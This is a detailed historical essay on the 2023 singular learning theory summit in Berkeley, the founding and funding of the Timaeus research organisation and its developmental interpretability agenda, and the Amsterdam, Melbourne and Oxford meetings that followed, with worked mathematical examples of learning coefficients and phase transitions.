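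Lang called the talk excellent and told readers they could watch the video instead of reading the written note. His account is good evidence that someone outside algebraic geometry could follow the central argument of the proof. He wasn't a typical newcomer, though, because he had already done research on information theory and on networks with built-in symmetries.

### Phase transitions and a learner's questions

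The SLT High track began with "The Logic of Phase Transitions", on how to use the free energy formula to reason about learning. Its third lecture gave intuitions for the learning coefficient. Watanabe also discussed phase transitions in a keynote of about half an hour. According to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, he explained that they dominate how modern learning machines learn.

Carroll gave a talk on the same subject, using toy loss landscapes to show why the learning coefficient λ matters so much to phase transitions, and then presented the small ReLU networks from his thesis. A landscape with a single weight w and excess loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ is enough to show the effect. The excess loss is zero at both w = −1 and w = 1, so both weights are optimal, but near each one it grows as the square of the distance from −1 and as the fourth power of the distance from 1. Their learning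 coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of the flatter solution, w = 1, is about 16 times that of the other at n = 1,000 and about 90 times at n = 1,000,000.

Carroll's posts, written as companion reading to the Primer, use one-parameter examples too, and Lang's comments on them show difficulty that was partly about vocabulary. Lang thought the equation w₁w₂ = 0 had just one singularity, where the two lines cross. Carroll counted every point on both lines as a singularity of the loss, because the loss is at its minimum there and its slope is therefore zero. Both usages are correct, since Lang was describing the set of perfect parameters and Carroll was describing the loss function. Lang still thought the terminology was somewhat bad.

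Lang also noted that in an example with two valleys of different depth, the posterior would end up in the deeper one, while gradient descent would stay in whichever valley it started in. He suggested that the Bayesian picture of SGD could therefore hold at most for networks with many parameters, where there may be ways around the ridge between valleys. He also questioned the word "sudden". In studies of grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, the change can take up most of the training time and looks abrupt because the graphs use a logarithmic scale. But he thought the gap between theory and practice might be smaller than Carroll had suggested, because modern language models often see each example only once, so the number of training steps rises with the number of examples.

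This last point helps because it makes the horizontal axes of the two processes comparable, but the gap remains because SGD still behaves like the ball in the valley.

### The toy model in the second week

The in-person week included research talks, open discussion and a worked application of the Primer's material. For the application, the organisers chose *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, and planned to examine the algebraic geometry behind it. The paper suited both groups because interpretability researchers already knew its model, which was small enough for mathematicians to analyse by hand.

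The model takes a list of features, each a number for how strongly something is present in the input. It squeezes the list into fewer hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Superposition means that the network stores more features than it has hidden numbers. With two hidden numbers, each feature has an arrow in the plane. If only feature i is present, with strength x, then the model's output for feature j is

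ReLU(x · (wᵢ·wⱼ) + bⱼ),

where wᵢ·wⱼ is the dot product of the two arrows and bⱼ is an adjustable number called a bias.

Suppose there are four features, with arrows of length 1 pointing along the four compass directions and all the biases at zero. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, so the model reproduces the feature that is present. Its dot product with any of the others is 0 or −1, and the ReLU outputs zero in both cases. So the network stores four features perfectly in two hidden numbers if only one occurs at a time. Five arrows in a pentagon don't work as well. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so each feature leaks into its two neighbours at almost a third of its strength. Negative biases reduce the leak but also weaken the correct output.

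SLT applies because these arrangements are degenerate in different ways. Rotating all the arrows together changes no dot product, so every arrangement has at least that free direction. A network can also ignore a feature by giving it an arrow of length zero and a negative bias. The output for that feature is then zero regardless of the bias's exact size, so the bias is another free direction. Arrangements that ignore features thus tend to have a lower λ but a higher loss. Under these conditions, the free energy formula predicts a phase transition from an arrangement that represents few features to one that represents more.

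At the time of the summit, it was not clear that this happened. The fourth SLT High lecture reported preliminary work on the model. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, published in July, the organisers wrote that they had verified by hand, in this one model, how the geometry of the loss relates transitions in training to transitions in the posterior. But they also put completing that analysis first on their list of tasks for the next six months. In May 2024, Murfet told Filan on AXRP that he and his colleagues had been sceptical about a year earlier, because even in toy settings it wasn't very clear that the theory's prediction held. The summit taught phase transitions as the centre of a research programme before anyone had shown convincingly that they occur in a network of interest. Chen and colleagues published the finished analysis later in 2023.

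### The hackathon

The organisers devoted a weekend to a hackathon for developing new tools based on SLT. In their funding proposal on Manifund a few weeks later, they listed the recordings, the forthcoming notes and the new research agenda among the summit's results, but no tools.

The LLC estimator, the most important tool in the field, appeared soon after the summit. Timaeus' list of publications and events, *Latest News*, dates Lau and colleagues' paper on the LLC to 23 August 2023, less than eight weeks later. There is no sign that the estimator came out of the hackathon, and a paper with new theory and experiments would usually take longer than eight weeks.

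### Who took part

In the Manifund proposal, the organisers reported roughly 140 online participants and 40 in person as evidence of the team's record. They did not say whether online participants were people who registered or people who watched, or whether the 140 included the 40 who attended in person.

The organisers also did not publish a breakdown by field, so the number of mathematicians who were new to alignment is unknown, though it was probably small. The organisers' three stated aims all concern SLT and its uses, and do not include teaching alignment to mathematicians. They advertised on LessWrong, where most readers already know about alignment. The announcement most likely to reach other mathematicians was Lin's post on a mathematics institute's blog, which explained what alignment is. But Lin published it on the Saturday before the Monday opening, after the organisers had warned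 that rooms might be gone. Mathematicians who learned of the summit from that post could easily have watched the Primer, but few could have arranged to spend a week in Berkeley.

Most of the mathematicians known to have taken part already had a connection to SLT. Murfet had turned to alignment before the summit. Carroll describes his interest in alignment as newfound, but he had begun posting about SLT on LessWrong before the summit opened. Watanabe is the clearest case of someone from the established theory who took up alignment afterwards. His 2024 survey has a subsection on alignment and mentions developmental interpretability as a use of the learning coefficient. The keynote may have contributed to that, though he could equally have followed the new research because it used his theory.

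The teaching of SLT to newcomers is easier to document. Filan had no background in SLT and thought of the Primer as "some sort of summer school thing". Quintin Pope, a guest on his podcast, was one of the people who had made him curious. Filan told Murfet that he was the person heard asking "kind of basic questions" in the recordings. Within weeks he was reviewing a draft of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, and the organisers thanked him for this, along with Carroll and Bilal Chughtai.

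Filan did not become an advocate of SLT after the lectures. Almost a year later he was still pressing Murfet on whether phase transitions matter outside toy examples, since the loss of a large language model mostly falls smoothly during training. He also recalled, with some irony, a time in 2023 when everyone around him seemed to be talking about SLT as "the key to everything". The week of lectures had taught him enough to ask the right questions, which is reasonable for a primer. But he is only one listener, and he was unusually well prepared because he already interviewed alignment researchers about technical work.

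### Recordings and notes

On Manifund, the organisers reported over 30 hours of recorded lectures. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* and Carroll's *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* both give over 20 hours. In the former, the figure refers to lectures on "the necessary background material", so the higher figure may include the second week's research talks. If the lectures were as long as the two physics lectures, 20 hours would be about 15 lectures, or three a day for the five days of the Primer.

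The recordings stayed in use after the summit. In August 2023, *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!* (2023) recommended several of them as preparation for the autumn conference in Oxford. A reader of Carroll's series later found that the link to them no longer worked, and Carroll explained that the playlist had splintered and supplied another. Timaeus's reading list *Learn about SLT*, which also includes work from 2024, still directs learners to the first and third SLT High lectures.

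The organisers also promised about 200 pages of lecture notes "soon", but these do not seem to have come out. Timaeus' publication list, which runs from January 2023 to January 2026, does not include them. *Learn about SLT* recommends Carroll's posts, Watanabe's books and a set of pen-and-paper exercises that Zach Furman published in August 2024, but no notes from the summit. Some of the material may have reached readers through blog posts. The organisers had also planned posts based on the Primer, and in November 2023 Hoogland published one called *Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics*, whose title is close to the subject of the physics lectures.

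## The founding of Timaeus

The summit's four organisers began planning an organisation in June 2023, the month the summit opened. They published a research agenda on 12 July, ten days after the summit was due to close, and then sought funding on Manifund. On 22 October they announced Timaeus, named after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to the regular solids. The organisation acknowledged in the announcement that Plato was wrong about this, but saw in the dialogue an early form of the idea that mathematics is surprisingly good at explaining nature.

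### The agenda as a research plan

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden wrote *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Their working hypothesis was that a network learns enough in phase transitions for researchers to make sense of the finished network by studying its transitions one at a time. They did not believe that a network learns everything this way.

The four also tied the hypothesis to SLT by conjecturing that most of the many sudden changes machine learning researchers had reported during training were phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, with a matching shift in the posterior. They admitted that this idea is odd even as physics, because water freezes through the collective behavior of a vast number of molecules, whereas one training run is more like the path of a single molecule. They still expected a connection because the geometry of the loss shapes both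 the posterior and the training run.

One of their two main examples came from work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". These heads form within a short stretch of training, at about the same time as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. The other example was the toy model of superposition from the summit.

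The four also expected the same transitions to recur across networks. They compared networks to mice, which are all different but have the same organs in the same arrangement, so a biologist who dissects one learns about the rest. A commenter on the post argued that safety teams most need to detect transitions, because a network changes gradually enough between them for people to extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves.

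The first phase of the plan was six months of checks. The team would finish analysing the toy model and do the same for induction heads. They would then turn to other networks, with tasks ranging from vision to code, in which researchers had already found circuits. A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out a recognisable computation. These networks gave the team a way to check their method, because a method that follows training ought to detect when a known circuit appears.

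*Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposes tracking the loss on training data and on held-out data, the learning coefficient, and the singular fluctuation. The singular fluctuation, which also comes from Watanabe's theory, sets the average gap between a Bayesian learner's error on new examples and its error on the training examples. The geometric measures matter because a network can reorganise itself while its loss barely changes. Wherever the measurements indicated a transition, the team would save a copy of the network, work out what its parts were computing, and compare that with the circuits in the finished model.

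At each transition they also wanted to sort the weights into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones. In the example of the ball in two valleys, the ball's position x is a state variable because it jumps, and the number b is a control variable because it changes slowly and causes the jump. If only a few hundred weights in a large network jumped at a given transition, a person could hope to study them. In a second phase, with no fixed length, they would develop finer measurements of the structure that forms.

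The founders described a modest and an ambitious use for developmental interpretability. The modest use was to show researchers when and where to apply other tools inside a network, and perhaps to let engineers stop a training run when something like deceptiveness starts to form. The ambitious use drew on logic, Murfet's earlier field. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof and a program are two descriptions of the same object. For instance, a proof that "A and B" implies "A" corresponds to a program that takes a pair and returns its first element, and each rule in the proof is a step in building the program. The four founders hoped to read a network's history of transitions in a similar way, as a record of how training assembled the "program" that the network runs. They cited preliminary work on a different class of models, but had not read a neural network this way.

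They also described how the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with a few large structures such as induction heads forming in them while nearly everything else develops gradually. Transitions might also be so common that nobody could tell which ones mattered. A typical transition might involve most of the network, so understanding it would be as hard as understanding the whole model. Or researchers might understand each transition separately but be unable to combine the pieces into an account of the finished network.

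The four had some evidence against the possibility that transitions involve most of the network. Earlier experiments had found that networks can learn well even when training is allowed to move the weights in only a few directions. The four were also not very worried that there would be too many transitions to study. In the discussion under the post, the team replied that small transitions are hard to see at all, so research would start with large ones and work down as far as computing power allowed. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it is less reassuring for safety, since a dangerous change could be small.

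The plan was unusually frank about failure for a document meant to attract collaborators, but it set no threshold for success. The four did not say what share of structures would count as "enough", or how sharp a change had to be to count as a transition, so they had to judge for themselves whether the first phase had succeeded. In the agenda, they expected to know after six months whether the approach "has legs". They went further in their Manifund proposal, where they expected to have enough evidence by then "to confirm" that it was viable. In the 2024 follow-up proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus reported success but acknowledged that larger models do not undergo transitions as sharp as those in small ones.

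Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical work on alignment Murfet had found easier to follow than most, later reviewed the agenda and called it one of the most interesting in the field. But Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be central to it. SLT might explain why networks generalise even if they don't learn in jumps, and Kosoy thought this explanation mattered more because alignment methods also have to generalise correctly.

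### Money from individual regrantors

When the four posted their proposal on Manifund, they had no other funding, though they had applied to two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed. They said the money they requested would cover the first phase of the agenda.

Most of what they raised came through regranting. Manifund describes this as a donor giving a budget to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who decide where the money goes. Manifund can veto a grant but defers strongly to the regrantor's judgement, and it publishes the regrantor's name, the amount and the written reasons. It launched its first round in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. An anonymous donor had provided $1.5 million, most of the pool.

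Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave the largest share. The other regrantors were Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Weinberg offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Hubinger accepted.

Published totals range from $142,000 to $144,650, perhaps partly because the money arrived in stages. The project had about $112,000 by early August, before Kidd contributed $20,000. Timaeus gave the total as $142,000 in October. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review of Manifund's grants, put the four regrantors' contributions at $143,200. The other $1,450 in the highest figure could be small donations from other users of the site, which Manifund also accepts. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* rounds the sum to $143,000 and dates all of it to August 2023, slightly too early for Kidd's contribution.

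Kidd, a physicist by training who co-directs MATS, the mentoring programme in which Hoogland had written his introduction to SLT, explained his reasons most fully. He thought developmental interpretability was underexplored and might eventually help to predict and steer dangerous abilities. He was impressed by Hoogland's research and by the way Hoogland took criticism, and he had recently met Murfet at a conference in Australia. Another reason was that Australia had produced many good researchers in machine learning and AI safety but had no dedicated organisation to employ them, and Murfet was determined to build an academic safety lab in Melbourne.

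Hoogland and Murfet had told Kidd that they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and Kidd thought larger funders were reluctant or at least slower. Hoogland estimated that one paper would cost $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time. Kidd had $50,000 to give away in total, so he paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund another half. At that price, the whole Manifund sum would pay for about three and a half papers.

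Kidd said he did not entirely grasp the research direction, even after reading several of the team's posts and watching several of their talks. He was also concerned that Hoogland was young to run a research organisation, that Murfet was new to AI safety, and that the university might not be supportive.

Other supporters were in a similar position. Richardson liked the agenda because it was new, carefully planned and important if true, but did not feel able to judge its chances of success. Adam Gleave, who advised Timaeus informally and gave money in 2024, wrote under the follow-up proposal that he did not understand SLT well enough to assess it. He was sceptical of such theories in general because he had seen elegant approximations of neural networks explain little. He praised the team's execution and expected them to change course if the theory proved unproductive.

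Several of the people who vouched for Timaeus were backing the team and could not vouch for the mathematics. Hubinger could judge the team better than most because he had supervised Hoogland at MATS. Richardson considers this the ideal case for regranting, since a donor who trusts Hubinger benefits from what he privately knows. However, Hubinger's grant is weaker as independent evidence for the theory because he was close to the team. Besides having mentored Hoogland, he was the main funder and became one of Timaeus's two advisers.

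Hoogland told Richardson that this was the team's first research funding and that it let them start months earlier than they otherwise could have. He was "pretty sure" that the public record of who had backed them helped them win later grants, including $500,000 from SFF. Manifund says the same about the comments by Hubinger and Kidd. Manifund uses the case to raise money for regranting and has since claimed a very large return on it, which is a reason to discount its estimate of the grant's importance somewhat. Still, Kidd wrote about other funders' slowness before anyone knew how Timaeus would turn out.

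At the launch, the founders said they could use another $500,000 and would try to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as they hoped. According to Timaeus, it secured $800,000 between October 2023 and about the middle of 2024, enough to last until January 2025.

### The founding team and the summit's part in it

Hoogland became executive director. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health technology company. Van Wingerden, who had the same degree, also from Amsterdam, and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, led strategy and outreach. The first hires were two research assistants, George Wang and Sai Niranjan. The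 two advisers were Hubinger and David Dalrymple, known as Davidad.

Murfet was more loosely attached to Timaeus. One version of the announcement lists him as research director, while another leaves him out of the core team and credits him with establishing the agenda to which Timaeus contributes. He kept his post in Melbourne, and the 2024 proposal describes Timaeus as collaborating closely with his group there. Timaeus had no main office, and its staff met through online seminars, a Discord server and occasional workshops. Another organisation, Ashgro, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering grants on its behalf.

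The founders gave the summit much of the credit for their agenda. In the agenda, they wrote that developmental interpretability had "grown out of a meeting" of the two communities, and on Manifund they described the agenda as the culmination of the summit. But Murfet had sketched the idea before the summit, in the "SLT for Alignment Plan". The same four people organised the summit, signed the agenda and founded Timaeus. They began planning the organisation in June, either before the summit opened or less than two weeks into it. Hoogland already knew their main funder from MATS.

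The summit clearly gave them a track record, which both Kidd and Richardson counted in the team's favour. It also gave them an audience for their agenda, which they might otherwise have taken longer to finish. Without the summit, the four would probably still have written some version of the agenda and looked for funding, but they would have had less to show a funder who could not follow the mathematics.

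The announcement lists thirteen collaborators, six of them at the University of Melbourne. The other seven included Simon Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer in Amsterdam, and Calin Lazaroiu, a mathematical physicist with posts in Madrid and Bucharest. Timaeus did not say which of the seven it had met through the summit, so it is unclear whether the summit widened the group.

### Why Timaeus wanted established scientists

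In the announcement, Timaeus argued that AI safety had too few senior researchers and mentors. The young researchers already in the field would grow into these roles, but the founders thought the problem was too urgent to wait for them, so they wanted to bring in scientists already established elsewhere.

A professor of geometry or statistical physics usually has no obvious way to start working on alignment. Much of the literature uses unfamiliar terms, and switching fields means giving up an advantage built over decades. SLT offered problems that such people could work on with their existing skills, such as calculating a learning coefficient or explaining a transition in a small model. Alongside such projects, Timaeus planned to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, modeled on the mathematical methods courses that physics students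 take.

Kidd's experience at MATS partly supports this. He had found that many former physicists and mathematicians were deeply interested in AI safety but had no route into it. But these people already cared about the problem, and many had left their old fields. Timaeus also hoped to reach scientists who had not yet thought about it.

The plan also posed a difficulty, because a geometer can calculate learning coefficients for years without forming a view on alignment, as Watanabe's school had done for two decades. A scientist recruited this way could supervise a student's mathematics immediately, but could not tell the student whether the result would help make an AI system safe. To supply the mentors the field lacked, Timaeus would have to teach its recruits about alignment as well as give them problems.

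### The worry about speeding up AI

Any theory that explains how neural networks learn might also help companies build more powerful ones. The founders raised this risk separately for the research and the outreach.

They wrote on Manifund that they thought the danger from the research was quite low for the next year, but they were less confident about the longer term. They declined to describe how they thought the danger could arise, presumably because a description could itself help someone building more capable systems.

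Murfet gave a fuller answer in May 2024, when Filan asked why people worried about AI should not stay away from SLT. His answer depended on whether progress in AI would stall. If scaling existing methods is enough to produce dangerous systems, they will arrive anyway, and a little more theory will make hardly any difference. But if progress stalls until someone has a real insight into architecture, training or data, a good theory of how data shape a network could supply that insight, and SLT research might do serious harm. He said that he and Gietelink Oldenziel differed somewhat on the question.

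Filan pointed out that the same question applies to alignment. Theory is most valuable if alignment needs it and capabilities do not, and most dangerous if the reverse is true. If both need it, or neither does, the answer depends on how fast each would advance. Murfet thought the evidence so far favoured theory. He believed AI had become more capable with essentially no help from theory, because large learning machines "want to work", whereas experiments had not yet done much for alignment. He added that it would be embarrassing to face catastrophe and then discover that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

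He promised to reconsider if progress reached a plateau that theory seemed likely to break. This promise is the weak part of his answer, because a published theorem cannot be withdrawn. If SLT turned out to hold the missing insight, every AI company might already have access to the relevant papers by the time the plateau was visible. Murfet recognised a related problem. A single theoretical result can suddenly explain many experiments, so he thought his estimate of the risk could look foolish within six months.

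One concern about outreach was that some of the scientists Timaeus drew into AI would end up making it more powerful. The founders replied that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk on their own as it became more visible. They thought the only open questions were when these scientists would start contributing and what they would work on, and that Timaeus could influence both for the better. Their claim about what scientists would work on is persuasive, since a physicist who enters the field through an alignment project is more likely to stay with alignment than one who enters through a job at an AI company. But if Timaeus brings scientists in sooner, any who go on to make AI more powerful may also start sooner. The founders' argument therefore holds only if enough recruits stay in safety research, and in 2023 they had no figures on that.

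The Manifund proposal's goals for the six months also included a confidential assessment of the risk that developmental interpretability would advance capabilities, and the founders said they had included a fellowship for this work. At the launch in October, they promised "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of the research sprint then under way, and said they were seeking advice from other alignment researchers and organisations.

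When Murfet spoke to Filan the following May, he said he had discussed the question with many people, including his colleagues at Timaeus and junior researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation. The team prioritised directions that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities, but he did not have "a very systematic way" of dealing with the trade-off. In the 2024 proposal, Timaeus committed to assessing the risk of each project and deciding case by case whether to publish. The proposal's list of achievements from the first phase included neither a completed assessment nor a fellow. The assessment was meant to be confidential, so it may exist, but Timaeus does not seem to have announced its completion.

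## The Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford meetings of autumn 2023

In the autumn after the Berkeley summit, the founders of Timaeus helped run three smaller meetings: a university workshop in Amsterdam, a weekend hackathon in Melbourne and a week-long conference near Oxford. The first two took place before Timaeus announced itself on 22 October. The three meetings had very different formats, and none copied Berkeley's.

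### Four days on one paper in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam workshop ran from 18 to 21 September on the university's Science Park campus. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, then a postdoctoral researcher there, posted the invitation and programme on his website and was due to give four of the ten scheduled talks. He was later first author of *You Are What You Eat*, which argues at length that SLT matters for alignment, but the invitation to *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023) does not mention alignment.

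The invitation instead presents deep learning as a mathematical puzzle. Neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly, yet they do well on new data. The invitation then explains that the RLCT, a number geometers already know, largely controls how well such a model generalises. Developmental interpretability appears near the end, as a more ambitious programme that the workshop would only have time to touch on. A geometer could accept the invitation and attend the workshop without forming an opinion about the dangers of AI.

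The detailed programme, *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* (2023), sets aside Monday for background from each discipline. Zach Furman was to introduce machine learning, and Gietelink Oldenziel was to introduce Bayesian statistics. Pepin Lehalleur would then explain regular and singular models, and Louis Jaburi would explain analytic geometry, followed by Pepin Lehalleur again on the learning coefficient.

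The notes for Gietelink Oldenziel's talk recommend an example that expresses the statistics in geometric terms. If a network predicts a number and the noise in the data is Gaussian, the excess loss is, up to a constant, the squared distance between the network's function and the true one, averaged over the inputs. For the two-weight network whose correct output is zero, this is the average of (w₁w₂x)², which gives the w₁²w₂² in the earlier example.

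Jaburi spoke about why the theory needs functions to be analytic and not just smooth. Smooth functions have derivatives of every order but need not equal a power series. For example, suppose the excess loss is exp(−1/w²), with the value 0 at w = 0. It is below ε when |w| is less than 1/√(−log ε), an interval of width 0.66 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.47 at ε = 0.00000001. The width shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so there is no positive λ and the volume law fails. A network with tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, avoids this problem because its loss is analytic.

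For the learning coefficient, the programme suggests the well-known A, D and E singularities. The losses w₁² + w₂², w₁² + w₂⁴ and w₁² + w₂⁶ belong to the A series. For the second, the region where the loss is below ε has a width of about ε^(1/2) in w₁ and ε^(1/4) in w₂, so its area shrinks like ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4. The first has λ = 1 and the third has λ = 2/3. This ordering may surprise a geometer, because the more complicated singularities have smaller λ, which makes the model simpler in Watanabe's sense.

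On Tuesday, Pepin Lehalleur was to present the free energy formula and the phase transitions that follow from it. The organisers left nearly two hours for an open discussion of how these transitions relate to the ones people see in training, because they considered the question unresolved. They also expected a basic objection that morning, that singularities shouldn't matter to statistics because singular points take up no volume and a computer rounds every weight. The volume law suggests an answer. λ describes the whole region of nearly optimal parameters around a singularity, and rounding hardly changes the size of that region as long as it is much wider than the rounding error.

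Wednesday was set aside for Lau and colleagues' paper on estimating the LLC, released less than four weeks earlier. Furman was to present the paper, and van Wingerden was to show how to compute the estimate in practice. The afternoon was free.

Thursday began with small groups working on code for the estimator. A talk after lunch covered finding λ exactly with algebraic geometry, and the programme mentions Newton polygons as a possible topic. A Newton polygon replaces some of the work of resolving a singularity with a drawing. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the exponents of the two terms are plotted as the points (2, 0) and (0, 4) and joined by a line. The diagonal through the origin crosses that line at (4/3, 4/3), and λ is the reciprocal, 3/4. The loss w₁²w₂² has a single point at (2, 2), which gives λ = 1/2, and m = 2 because the diagonal passes through a corner of the diagram. The drawing can give the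 wrong value if the coordinates are badly chosen. The expanded terms of (w₁ − w₂)² suggest λ = 1, but the low-loss region is a strip of width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. The method therefore still needs someone to choose good coordinates, which geometers are trained to do.

The last session covered the theory's weak points and had nine suggested topics. One was the condition that keeps the noise in proportion to the excess loss. Watanabe's textbook contains an example that violates this condition and for which the free energy formula fails, and the organisers wondered whether anyone could understand such failures in general. Other topics were which parts of the theory still hold for ReLU networks and what the singular fluctuation means. The topic closest to alignment, described in a single line, was whether SLT can contribute anything on generalisation to data unlike the training data.

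The timetable for the four days included ten hours of talks and about eight hours of discussion and group work. The generous time for discussion suited people who knew one of the three disciplines well and very little about the other two.

### A weekend of code in Melbourne

The hackathon took place on 7 and 8 October in the University of Melbourne's chemistry building. Timaeus ran it with Responsible AI Development, a group at the university, and AI Safety Melbourne, which advertised it to data scientists, coding enthusiasts and anyone curious. Participants needed no knowledge of developmental interpretability, though the hosts recommended experience with Python and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Unlike the Amsterdam invitation, the advertisement opened with a point about safety, that people cannot easily make a system safe if they don't understand it.

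The hosts promised an introduction, a list of open problems and demonstration notebooks, which are documents that mix explanation with runnable code. People could form teams on the day, work alone or join online. The event lasted two days of seven hours each, including lunch, so a realistic project would have been to train a small network, save copies during training and estimate the LLC of each copy to see whether the value jumps.

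It is unclear what the participants built. The hosts do not seem to have published an attendance figure or a list of projects. The hackathon probably produced some work, since Timaeus followed it with an online demo day in November where independent and junior researchers could show unfinished projects. In its first progress update, published in February 2024, Timaeus listed the hackathon among its events but did not link any of its four papers to it. Two of the papers were mostly or entirely finished before the October launch, and all four had authors from Timaeus, Murfet's circle in Melbourne or the small group of independent researchers around them.

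The hackathon was the least promising of the three meetings for recruiting mathematicians, because a geometer with no programming experience would have been a beginner among people who had some. It was better suited to finding research assistants and testing whether newcomers could use the new tools.

### The conference near Oxford

The organisers held the Developmental Interpretability Conference at Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, from 5 to 12 November. Van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had invited applications in late August in *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, and later added that the conference was full. Attendance was free, including lodging and food, but the organisers did not promise to pay for travel.

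The Oxford organisers wrote that superintelligent AI poses a serious risk to humanity and gave this as their motive, but they also invited people who doubted it to contribute "on their own terms". This approach fell between that of Amsterdam, where the invitation did not mention the subject, and that of Melbourne, where it came first.

In its February update, Timaeus reported that the conference had brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. It is unclear how many were new collaborators, because two weeks before the conference Timaeus had already named collaborators in Madrid, Amsterdam and Melbourne, leaving only Japan unrepresented. The conference may therefore have brought existing collaborators together more than it recruited new ones, which still has some value for an organisation that worked mostly online.

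Murfet's slides for *Algorithms as Phases* (Murfet, 2023) are dated 12 November, the last day of the conference. He began with logic, which had occupied him before SLT, and quoted John von Neumann's prediction that formal logic would become less combinatorial and move closer to thermodynamics. He then asked whether large language models reason and, if so, how that reasoning emerges in training.

Murfet took up the July agenda's comparison between training a network and building a proof. He imagined a learner that sees pairs (x, y), where y is f(x) plus some noise, and has to find an algorithm that computes f. The learner would begin in confusion and arrive at the algorithm in stages that reflect how the algorithm is put together.

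He described the stages as phase transitions and derived several rules from the free energy formula. If one region of parameters has both higher loss and higher λ than another, the posterior never switches between them, because the second region is better at every n. Otherwise, the switch comes when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. In the earlier example of a simple and an accurate region, this ratio is 200, so the switch comes at n = 1,460.

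But a third region can prevent a switch between two others, an effect Murfet called screening. Suppose that example also had a third region, with a loss 0.002 above the accurate region's and a λ 0.5 above the simple region's. The posterior would then move from the simple region to the third at about n = 370, and from the third to the accurate one at about n = 6,600. At n = 1,460, where the direct switch would otherwise happen, the third region is about 3,000 times as probable as either of the others, so the direct switch never occurs. Anyone who compared only the two original regions would look for a switch in the wrong place. This is a difficulty for developmental interpretability, because nobody can list all the competing regions of a large network.

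### Two days on the derivative of an algorithm

After the conference, Timaeus held a two-day programme that introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems in one part of its agenda. This was almost certainly *Derivatives in Logic and Learning* (2023), a workshop at Wytham Abbey on 13 and 14 November. Gietelink Oldenziel organised it with Will Troiani, a doctoral student in Melbourne and Paris. According to Troiani's website, *Our brains will never know*, his thesis interprets proofs in linear logic as polynomials, so he, like Murfet, works between logic and geometry. Murfet's slide file is titled "Intro LL workshop", where "LL" presumably stands for linear logic, so he may have meant the talk as an introduction to the workshop.

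The organisers wanted a small group and described the workshop as an extended brainstorming session with a few informal talks. They asked what the derivative of an algorithm is, what it computes, and whether the way a machine learns an algorithm reflects the algorithm's structure.

A program either has a given instruction or doesn't, so the idea of differentiating it is easier to understand when its inputs are uncertain. For example, one program reads the same bit twice and outputs 1 if the two readings differ. Without errors, it always outputs 0. If each reading is independently wrong with a small probability h, it outputs 1 with probability 2h(1 − h), which has derivative 2 at h = 0. For a program that outputs 0 without reading anything, the derivative is 0. The two programs compute the same function, but their derivatives differ because the first uses its input twice and the second never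 uses it. Linear logic is a natural setting for this because it tracks how many times an input is used.

Murfet ended his slides with a chain of conjectured links. The structure of a learning process would correspond to the structure of singularities, and that to equations among the derivatives of the loss. Those equations would correspond to equations in a version of linear logic with derivatives, and these to the structure of algorithms. He expected properties such as symmetry and modularity to be visible at both ends of the chain, but wrote that "we lack examples". The visitors' problem was to find some or to prove one of the links.

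Seventeen months later, *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) developed such a correspondence for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It places ordinary machines inside a larger, smooth family of noisy ones, so that geometry applies to them. The question was therefore fruitful, but the two people who answered it were an organiser of the workshop and the mathematician whose ideas it was about. Murfet had already published on derivatives of Turing machines in linear logic in 2018, so he and Troiani might well have written the paper without the workshop.

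### What each meeting asked of a mathematician

A visitor to Amsterdam had to attend background talks, read one paper closely and argue about its assumptions. This is ordinary work for a geometer, who could have been the most useful person in the room by Thursday. In Melbourne the visitor had to write code, and in Oxford to spend a week mostly learning about an agenda that other people had set. The two days on logic were the most demanding because the problem had no known method and required people willing to think about it for years.

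The invitations for Amsterdam and the logic workshop, which came closest to a mathematician's own interests, did not mention alignment. This was probably a sensible way to attract mathematicians, but it postponed the harder task of interesting them in alignment. In February, Timaeus listed the "geometry of program synthesis", the subject of Murfet's last slide, among its research priorities, hoping the work would help explain why an AI system might pursue goals or seek power. Timaeus expected the programme to take several years, so a logician who joined would have had to take the connection with alignment largely on trust.

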